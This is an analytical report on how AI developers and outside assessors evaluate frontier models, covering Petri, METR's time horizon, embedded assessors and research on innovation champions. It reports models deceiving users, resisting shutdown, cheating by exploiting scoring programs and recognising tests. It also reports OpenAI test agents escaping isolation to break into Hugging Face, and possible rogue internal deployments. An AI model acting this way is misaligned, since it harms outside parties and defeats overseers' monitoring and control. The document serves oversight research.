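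Anthropic spent more than an afternoon building a test of whether models rely on their written reasoning. Rebuilding it with Petri took about 15 minutes. Using Petri removes much of the implementation work that Nanda thinks researchers underestimate.

### What Petri's scores can support

For a pilot, Anthropic wrote 111 seed instructions and tested 14 models. Five models from three companies served as auditors and judges, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each tested model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results on most dimensions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates Anthropic called concerning.

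A ranking like this is more informative than any single score, because most of the scenarios don't try to provoke the behaviour in question. Suppose only 5 of the 111 scenarios tempt a model to resist shutdown. If it resists in all 5, scoring the maximum of 1 in each and 0 in the rest, its average is about 0.05, which looks harmless. Adding 100 unrelated scenarios would roughly halve that average without any change in the model. An executive therefore can't read 0.05 as a 5 per cent chance of misbehaviour in use, and a fixed limit on the score would mean little unless the scenarios stayed the same.

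The judge model adds further error. When the same judge scored transcripts twice, its two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did, but mostly agreed with those judges about other companies' models. A developer that used only its own model as judge could therefore get a flattering result unintentionally. Anthropic averaged scores from several judges to reduce such bias.

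Petri's scores are more persuasive when experiments change one part of a scenario at a time. Anthropic placed models inside fictional companies and planted evidence of wrongdoing in their files. Models reported it to outsiders more often when they worked autonomously and when senior managers were involved. In another version, the company was dumping clean water into the sea, and the files said this was safe. Some models still tried to report it, though less often, so they were probably responding partly to the story's structure, which an overall whistleblowing rate would not have shown.

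Petri's scenarios can also look artificial. Auditors used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people did in a large set of real chats, and asked almost six times as many questions per message. These signs may make the tested model aware that it is being evaluated.

Anthropic has included Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It reports the results, and the trial in which Bowman identified saboteurs from Petri transcripts suggests that its auditors also consider them. UK AISI tested Sonnet 4.5 with an early version of Petri and later made the tool a major part of its testing for whether models would sabotage AI research. No published rule makes a model's release depend on its Petri score.

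Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation non-profit, so that other companies will see Petri's results as neutral. The third version of Petri separates the auditor from the tested model, so users can adjust each separately. An add-on called Dish runs tests with the real product's instructions and scaffold, to make the scenarios harder for the model to recognise as tests.

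### The Anthropic–OpenAI exercise

In June and July 2025, before Petri's release, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own tests on each other's models. Anthropic ran its alignment evaluations on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of their models' safeguards so that filters wouldn't interfere with the tests. They published their findings in parallel that August.

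Anthropic looked at behaviours such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation and help with misuse. It found o3 at least as well aligned overall as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse, and every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree.

OpenAI tested whether models scheme and how they handle conflicting instructions, jailbreaks and questions that can lead them to invent facts. The Claude models did well on conflicting instructions but less well than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaks. In one test, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the factual questions, which kept errors down but made them less useful.

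Each company had developed its tests on its own models, so small differences between the two model families could come from the tests. The larger results are harder to dismiss. For instance, Anthropic rated o3 as equal to or better than its own models, even though it had a commercial reason to prefer its own.

The models tested in the exercise had already been released, so the results came too late to affect those decisions. Two months later, Anthropic published seed instructions that approximately reproduce its results, which let others run tests that had been private. Their publication doesn't show that OpenAI's findings led Anthropic to change any of its tests. OpenAI pointed to improvements in its next model, GPT-5, but these aren't evidence that its tests improved.

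### METR's time horizon

METR wanted to measure AI capability in human terms. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone.

METR estimates how long skilled professionals need for each task, then has the model attempt every task six times. It fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

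probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50 per cent horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and k is 1, the model should succeed at 80 per cent of half-hour tasks, 50 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

An evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, partly because staff have to fix broken runs and check for cheating. Some of the tasks are private, which keeps them out of training data but makes it hard for others to repeat the whole measurement. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, for example, takes its figures directly from METR.

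METR's time horizon measure spreads easily between developers because it puts every company's models on one scale. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the highest score, and that the major developers give METR free computing credits but no money. METR publishes the horizons of public models, but the measure's role in release decisions is less clear. Anthropic's threshold for automated R&D, for instance, isn't defined in hours.

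### The 16-hour ceiling

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. People had been timed on only 5 of these 31, and METR relied on estimates for the rest. GPT-5's measured time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes under the new version. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the change of tasks and to chance, so horizons from different versions aren't comparable.

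The enlarged suite soon became too easy. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). On 8 May, just over three months after releasing the suite, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take 16 hours and a model succeeds at 80 per cent of them. Under the formula, its horizon is 64 hours if k is 1 but 32 hours if k is 2. Only longer tasks, on which the model often fails, could show which value of k is right.

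Such tasks are expensive to make. METR estimates that horizons have doubled about every four months since 2023. At that rate, a suite meant to last two more years would need to allow for six doublings, from 16 hours to 1,024, or about half a year of full-time work. Few people would spend that long on a task to provide a comparison for a model.

Cheating also makes the results uncertain. METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. Suppose a model honestly completes 40 per cent of a set of eight-hour tasks, cheats on 30 per cent and fails the rest. With k at 1, the horizon could be any of the following.

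| Treatment of the runs with cheating | Success rate | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% | 5.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 57% | 10.7 hours |
| Count them as successes | 70% | 18.7 hours |

A model that cheats on a task hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it might have done it honestly if cheating had been impossible. For a safety decision, the cheating may matter more than the time horizon, and a single number doesn't show whether the model cheated.

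METR has tried other measures, including an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. On a public contest to train a small language model faster, six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The measure should take longer to reach a ceiling because it records the size of an improvement, not just success or failure.

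In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Open-ended tasks like this can distinguish between strong models for longer, but they cost more because people have to grade them.

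### Shared tools and shared blind spots

If every developer relied on the same test, they would all miss whatever it missed. Suppose two tests each miss 20 per cent of serious problems. If their failures are independent, together they miss 4 per cent, but if both miss the same problems, the second test adds nothing.

METR's tasks have a known bias of this kind, since nearly all are self-contained and can be scored by a computer. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of people timed on them so small and unrepresentative, that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the measure. METR concedes part of this, and has found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program checks the result.

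OpenAI's data on its own research suggest a large gap between METR's results and what AI can do in real work. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents succeeded alone at 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such figures to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real work. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because researchers familiar with a project work faster than the newcomers METR times. Still, a developer that relied on METR's suite alone could misjudge how much its models speed up its own research.

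However, Witkin's conclusion goes too far. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. On this evidence, the measure tracks progress on one kind of task fairly well but is poor at establishing the ability of a single model, which is what a release decision usually depends on.

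The re-analysis was possible because METR publishes its data and code. Sharing a tool spreads its faults, but it also lets more people look for them. A fault in Inspect could affect UK AISI, METR and every user of Petri, but any of them could notice and correct it.

Scenarios and judges are riskier to share than the software that runs them. Petri depends on people to think of behaviours worth testing, so a developer that ran only Anthropic's 111 published scenarios would rely on Anthropic's ideas about what can go wrong. Its models might also learn the scenarios from public training data. The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI was useful largely because the two companies had developed different tests. A developer can keep some of that variety with little extra work by running Petri with its own unpublished scenarios and a judge from another company.

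## What outside assessors can see and whom their findings reach

An outsider can run Petri on any model that is already on sale. An outside assessor (a person or body the developer doesn't employ) needs the developer's help to test a model before release or to check the developer's claims about it. Developers have given assessors early copies of models, unredacted risk reports, records of an incident and, more recently, desks in their offices. Assessors learn more at each of these steps, but the developer still has a say in what they see or publish.

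### Tests of unreleased models

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers also get some of the company's own results. Those measuring hacking or biology skills test the model with and without its safeguards, and several organisations have read its chain of thought to check for deliberate underperformance. Outside testing of GPT-5 included METR's time horizon measurement and a virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.

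Outsiders sometimes review a method instead of running a test. Before releasing gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain the model to reach High capability in biology or hacking. Few organisations had the resources to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI shared its method and results with outside reviewers over several weeks and asked for recommendations. It changed the final procedure in response, and gave reasons for the recommendations it didn't adopt. The reviewers improved the evidence while OpenAI could still use it, but this doesn't show that they changed the decision to release the model.

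OpenAI controls what these testers publish. They sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves their reports for confidentiality and accuracy. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published with its post make the outputs of an unreleased model and the terms of the contract confidential. Without OpenAI's permission, a tester bound by these terms could not warn the public about a serious problem found before launch or describe the restriction.

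Government institutes also depend on the developer's consent. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with both the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and UK AISI, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI*. An institute may need to keep its test questions secret from the developer, which could otherwise train on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that three Google DeepMind researchers have described tests in which Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. The researchers expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

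The non-profit Apollo Research writes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outside testers often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before the public release. A model can do damage inside the company long before then. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors its models and responds to alarms, which testers cannot learn by prompting a checkpoint. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo has an interest in concluding that embedded evaluators are necessary, because it hopes to place its own staff inside developers, but the points about timing and monitoring hold regardless.

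### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A reviewer of a risk report checks the argument, usually without repeating the developer's tests. METR first did this for Anthropic in October 2025, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out.

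METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published on 12 March, found that the later version generally represented the evidence clearly, though further analysis would have improved some parts.

METR was more critical of the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published on 8 May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this claim. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to answer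 such questions accurately. Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". If this was the survey of 16 staff described in the model's system card, the mistake made little numerical difference. Sixteen unanimous answers are compatible with up to about 17 per cent of such staff disagreeing, and 15 with up to about 18 per cent. Anyone could see from the system card that the sample was small, but noticing the miscount required access to more of the data.

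METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report, whose argument it thought didn't establish that conclusion. METR relied on evidence that had appeared since the release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research.

Anthropic planned to revise the report in response. By then Opus 4.6 had been on sale for about three months, so the review came too late to delay its release, though it could still improve the next argument.

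### Internal use at four companies

METR has also assessed how developers use their models internally, without waiting for a release. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the unedited chain of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored them.

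METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. It expected this to change within months.

Each company received a private report on itself and decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve it, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes after their comments.

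The companies kept considerable influence in other ways. Any company could withdraw without explanation until it approved the use of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. If companies with bad results are more likely to withdraw, the report will make the industry look safer than it is. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. The report is therefore more useful for understanding the industry than for deciding whether one company should release one model.

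### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. METR later reported that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

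OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, to investigate. They had two days on site at first, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people reading eight hours a day for the six days would have had about seven seconds for each item. The investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had considerably worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the AI analyses often missed key details, were wrong or were overconfident. The investigators still established more about the incident than outsiders could have learned from OpenAI's account alone, but they may have missed things.

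METR, Redwood and OpenAI published their reports on 26 August, a week before the first customers got GPT-6 Astra, so executives could have considered the findings before that launch. No public evidence shows how much weight executives gave them, and the investigation concerned other models. The break-in has also had legal consequences. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

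### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded assessor works temporarily inside the developer, with access to internal material. OpenAI tried this between 21 July and 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the company devices they used never left the building.

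OpenAI received a 61-page report on the weaknesses the assessors found. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, seven weeks after Astra's launch. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the assessors could not say independently what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

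On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these agreements from the assessors' side. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave. Thezvi quotes OpenAI's description of the work that METR and the interpretability company Goodfire will do.

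| Assessor | Question | Access | Duration | Reporting terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would the safeguards detect it? | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; staff whom OpenAI has authorised | Four months, six people | Two public reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
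| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misaligned behaviour that its tests and monitors missed? | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not given | Public findings, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Transluce | How good and how complete are OpenAI's alignment evaluations? | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected evaluations, transcripts and safety case documents | Six weeks from early December | Public report without results on internal-only models; unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee |
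| Goodfire | Can interpretability help monitor training runs and correct bad behaviour? | OpenAI's internal models, analysed with Goodfire's own platform | Not given | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire also publishes some |

METR can set its own priorities within the training run it studies. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitors, but they have not settled the scope.

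Three of the four agreements cover parts of OpenAI's process that earlier outside tests could hardly examine. Apollo will investigate whether training rewarded models for undermining their safeguards, METR will look for failures during a training run, and Transluce will assess the quality of the alignment evaluations. A good score on a poor evaluation gives decision makers little reason to approve a release, so Transluce's findings could affect how much weight they give every later score.

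OpenAI hasn't waited for these results before releasing models. It had published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra by 21 November, and Transluce's staff weren't due to start their six weeks until early December. Their findings can therefore only inform decisions about later models or changes to this one. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, a problem that bears directly on the quality of the alignment evaluations.

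### The dispute over employee-like access

In September, Sam Altman promised that outside evaluators would get employee-like access to OpenAI. Critics say the November agreements fall well short. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the scopes were very narrow and only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None can read the internal Slack messages in which employees discuss their work. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what assessors have overlooked.

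The terms support much of this criticism. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. OpenAI can't withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR proposed. Thezvi adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, though he welcomes the agreements as a first step.

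Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also consider the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to more employees and that there was a process for confirming what they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. CNA reports that developers also worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals.

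The industry has no common standard, but proposals exist. MINT Research notes that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute set out four levels of assurance in January 2026, in a framework with 47 co-authors. Transluce will describe its working conditions using a standard from an association of evaluators. Fear of leaks explains some limits, such as checks on staff and company-owned devices. It is a weaker reason to restrict which employees an assessor can interview, since the assessor is already bound to confidentiality.

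The restrictions may limit what the assessors can conclude. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said in December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but its account is consistent with the terms Apollo published in November. If Apollo reports that it found no subversion, readers will need to know which models, periods and records it could examine.

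### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic went further a month earlier. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

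METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR can describe the nature of any redaction and say whether it thinks the redaction is justified.

METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the contrast between the two companies is clearest in its access. At OpenAI it studies one training run and may later study the monitors. At Anthropic it can examine models, incidents and the company's practices, so it could check whether staff follow the safety policy.

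Anthropic gives other assessors less access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. At the lowest, organisations such as SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. Only METR has reached the highest level so far. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

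Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. Six people with an employee's access also receive an employee's volume of documents, and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. The Hugging Face investigators had the same difficulty with a single incident. The comparison also fails because METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while a bank can't remove its regulator's inspectors.

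### Independence from the developer

Payment is the most obvious threat to an assessor's independence. OpenAI offers to compensate all its pre-release testers, with money or free use of its models, and says payment never depends on the result. Some decline, including Transluce, which is accepting no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies equipment and a workspace. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess.

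Even if no payment depends on a particular result, an assessor may want the next contract. Of the four, Goodfire has the closest commercial relationship with OpenAI. Thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Thezvi thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work. Goodfire's findings may well improve OpenAI's models, but they would be weaker evidence for outsiders than a report by an assessor with no commercial ties.

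An unpaid assessor can still depend on the developer for access. METR is unusually frank about this in its *Frontier Risk Report*, writing that its work relies on good relationships with companies and that this influenced both the option of leaving silently and which redactions it chose to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful author might have cut such claims anyway, but an assessor that didn't need to be invited back would have had less reason to do so.

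If OpenAI redacts the material that proves a problem, Apollo Research can still state that it found the problem and explain how the redaction limits what readers can check. Apollo considers this right an essential part of the agreement. It improves on the summer's review of the monitors, when METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions.

Information from interviews is harder to publish. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week because it slowed down training. Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the monitoring records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. Readers might then learn that something was missing, but not that the monitor was off.

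OpenAI also chooses which staff Apollo can interview, although Apollo can suggest candidates. OpenAI approves the Transluce employees who take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A bank might reasonably vet a visiting auditor in the same way. Choosing the interviewees is more likely to bias the findings, because OpenAI may not choose the employees most worried about a safety problem.

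Developers also gain influence from the timing of publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants outside assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. This delay protects the public when a finding describes a security hole that attackers could use. But when a finding is about a model's goals or the company's conduct, the delay mainly benefits the developer, which may have released the model before anyone else hears of the problem.

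### Findings that reach a decision maker

Transluce's findings have the clearest route to someone who can stop a release. The complete, unredacted version goes to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a launch. That version includes the results on internal-only models, which the public won't see. Transluce can also take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee can use an outside report to check what management tells it.

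Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who can correct a model during training, before executives consider its release. Most of these researchers can't refuse the release if the correction fails. The 61-page report on OpenAI's monitors went to the company, but CNA doesn't say who read it. OpenAI says the report's findings helped it strengthen the system, which shows that engineers acted on them, but an executive may not have considered them when approving Astra.

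At Anthropic, METR's published reviews arrived after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had made their decisions. METR's embedded team has similar access to the people who assess risk for those two, so it could raise an objection while a draft is still under discussion. The terms CNA describes cover access and publication but don't give METR a role in approving releases. METR's influence therefore depends on whether its colleagues at Anthropic pass on its objections and on what executives expect it to publish.

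Published findings can influence executives indirectly and lead a company to change its procedures, even when they come too late to affect a particular launch. Altman made his September promise after details of the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed the field, and OpenAI says the November agreements also support its commitments under the White House accord on AI safety.

OpenAI and Transluce plan to run a follow-on assessment lasting about eight weeks in early 2027. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by thezvi, it would include broader access to models and information on how evaluation results inform release decisions. If OpenAI supplies records of specific decisions, Transluce could compare the evaluation results with what executives saw and how they responded. It would learn much less from a written description of the procedure. The two have not yet finalised the terms, including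 how much of this information Transluce could publish.

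## Champions with decision authority and the designers of tools

An assessor's report or a researcher's method has little effect on a release unless someone inside the company argues for it. Innovation researchers call this person a champion. Since the 1960s they have asked whether organisations adopt a new tool because of what its designers built or because someone powerful wants it. They studied chemicals, instruments and hospital equipment, and their methods and mistakes are useful for judging the much thinner evidence on AI developers.

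### Schön's champion and Witte's promoters

Donald Schön brought the term "champion" into innovation research with *Champions for Radical New Inventions* (1963). He wanted to explain why inventors in small firms, large corporations and military laboratories found it hard to sell truly new products to the US military. *Product Champion Who Makes the Implementation of Innovative Ideas*, a Japanese review of later research, describes Schön's champion as someone who has power and prestige, knows how to use a company's informal relationships, and has influence beyond a single specialty.

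Later definitions were looser. Modesto Maidique's 1980 definition requires only that a member of the organisation take up an idea for a new technology and be willing to risk their position or prestige for it. A junior researcher who pushes for her own tool is a champion by this definition, but by Schön's she would still need to find a champion.

In the 1970s, the German management scholar Eberhard Witte divided the champion's role in two. A power promoter uses rank to overcome other people's unwillingness, and an expert promoter uses specialist knowledge to solve problems that others can't. According to the encyclopedia chapter *Promotors and Champions of Innovation*, neither needs an official assignment, and both often do this work on top of their regular jobs.

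### Project SAPPHO

Stories about successful inventors can't show whether champions matter, because failed projects may have had champions too. Researchers at the University of Sussex reviewed the literature and found little or no study of failures and a strong tendency to mythologize inventors. They set up Project SAPPHO to compare successes with failures, and Freeman (1971) reported the first results in *Diffusion of Technical Innovation*.

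The team looked for pairs of innovations that used similar technology and were aimed at the same market, but where one had sold well and the other badly. It identified about 50 pairs in chemicals and scientific instruments and finished studying 29 of them. The researchers typically held three to six interviews for each innovation, with people such as the chief executive, the technical innovator and customers. They compared the two innovations in each pair on 201 measures.

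The successful innovators understood users' needs much better than the unsuccessful ones, paid more attention to marketing, developed their products more efficiently and made better use of outside advice. The people in charge of the successes were also usually more senior and had more authority. Freeman thought this authority helped them concentrate enough effort on the project and connect research with marketing. Most measures did not distinguish successes from failures. Nearly all the companies had patents, project teams and organised research, and nearly all ran into bugs. Differences in size, incentives and formal management techniques were unrelated to the outcome.

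The team later expanded the study to 43 pairs. AcaWiki's summary of Rothwell, Freeman and colleagues' *SAPPHO updated* (1974) lists the findings in order of strength, with seniority and authority first. The 43 pairs included the original 29, so this isn't an independent confirmation.

Some of the associations may also be due to chance, since about ten of the 201 measures would pass a conventional 5 per cent significance test even if none had anything to do with success. Freeman acknowledged that the choice of pairs might be biased. Companies may also put senior people in charge of projects that already look promising. The successful innovators usually had larger development teams and spent more money. Senior leaders may have used their authority to secure those resources, or the project's promise may have attracted both the leaders and the resources.

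### Chief executives and hospital equipment

Meyer and Goes (1988), in *Organizational Assimilation of Innovations*, compared the influence of a powerful supporter with that of the tool itself. They followed 12 new kinds of medical equipment through 25 hospitals in the American Midwest, which gave 300 decisions. Outside manufacturers developed the equipment, so the hospitals were in a similar position to an AI developer considering a test that outsiders built.

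Meyer and Goes scored each case from 1 to 9. A hospital scored 1 if its staff only knew about the equipment, 4 if someone had formally proposed buying it, 7 if the hospital had bought it and was trying it out, and 9 if it had since expanded, upgraded or replaced it. They then added groups of factors to a statistical model one at a time and measured how much more of the variation in scores each group explained.

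| Factors, in the order added | What the researchers measured | Extra variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Population density, income growth, patients on federal insurance | 4% |
| Hospital | Size, range of services, eagerness to enter new markets | 6% |
| Leaders in general | Chief executive's tenure and education, how recently physicians had trained | 1% |
| Equipment | Risk, skill required, visibility of its effects | 37% |
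| Equipment in a particular hospital | Fit with the staff's specialties, chief executive's advocacy, two combinations of other factors | 11% |

The equipment's characteristics mattered most, with a standardised effect of 0.61. Hospitals went furthest in adopting machines that were low-risk and easy to use and had visible effects. A chief executive's support for a particular machine also helped, with an effect of 0.28, but the executive's tenure and education had almost no effect. On this evidence, a tool's designer should care more about whether a company's leader wants the tool than about the leader's tenure or education.

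The comparison may understate the effect of advocacy. The researchers added equipment to the model first, so if chief executives tended to support machines that were easy to use, the variation these two factors share would be attributed to the equipment. The 37 per cent also comes from differences among only 12 machines, so a different 12 could have given a quite different figure.

The study may also overstate the effect because Meyer and Goes judged advocacy from interviews, and in 75 of the 300 cases the hospital had bought the equipment before the interviews began. Knowing that a purchase went through may make people remember the chief executive as more supportive. The researchers found no substantial discrepancies between informants' accounts of these cases, which is some reassurance, but all of those informants knew the outcome.

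### Why the evidence on champions is mixed

Researchers don't agree on who counts as a champion. In *Champions of Change and Organizational Development*, Thakhathi (2018) found that the literature was highly fragmented and that authors cited different sources for the concept, often superficially. He proposed returning to Schön's account and distinguished ten types of champion. If one study counts only executives and another counts any enthusiastic employee, their results can differ even if both are right.

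Eckhardt and Wagner searched 149 journals and conference proceedings and found 85 relevant articles. These focused more on what helps individuals act as champions, such as their skills, than on what helps at the organisational level. Eckhardt and Wagner also noted a lack of research on champions' negative characteristics. Studies of what makes a good champion don't show how a project would have gone without one.

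Many accounts also start from a success and then look for the person responsible. Suppose that 100 projects have a determined advocate and 100 do not, and that 10 in each group succeed. Someone who studies only the successful projects with advocates will find ten cases in which persistence seemed to work and miss the 90 in which it failed. The National Academies' *People and Technology in the Workplace* (1991) warned that three cases of successful adoption in hospitals could not explain why those hospitals had succeeded, particularly because the cases included no failures.

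Organisations may also introduce a champion at the same time as other changes. Suppose a hospital appoints a nurse to promote a new safety check, and in the same month starts training staff and sending wards weekly figures. If use of the check rises from 60 to 75 per cent, nobody can tell how much of the increase is due to the nurse. To find out, the hospital would have to give some wards the training and the figures but no champion.

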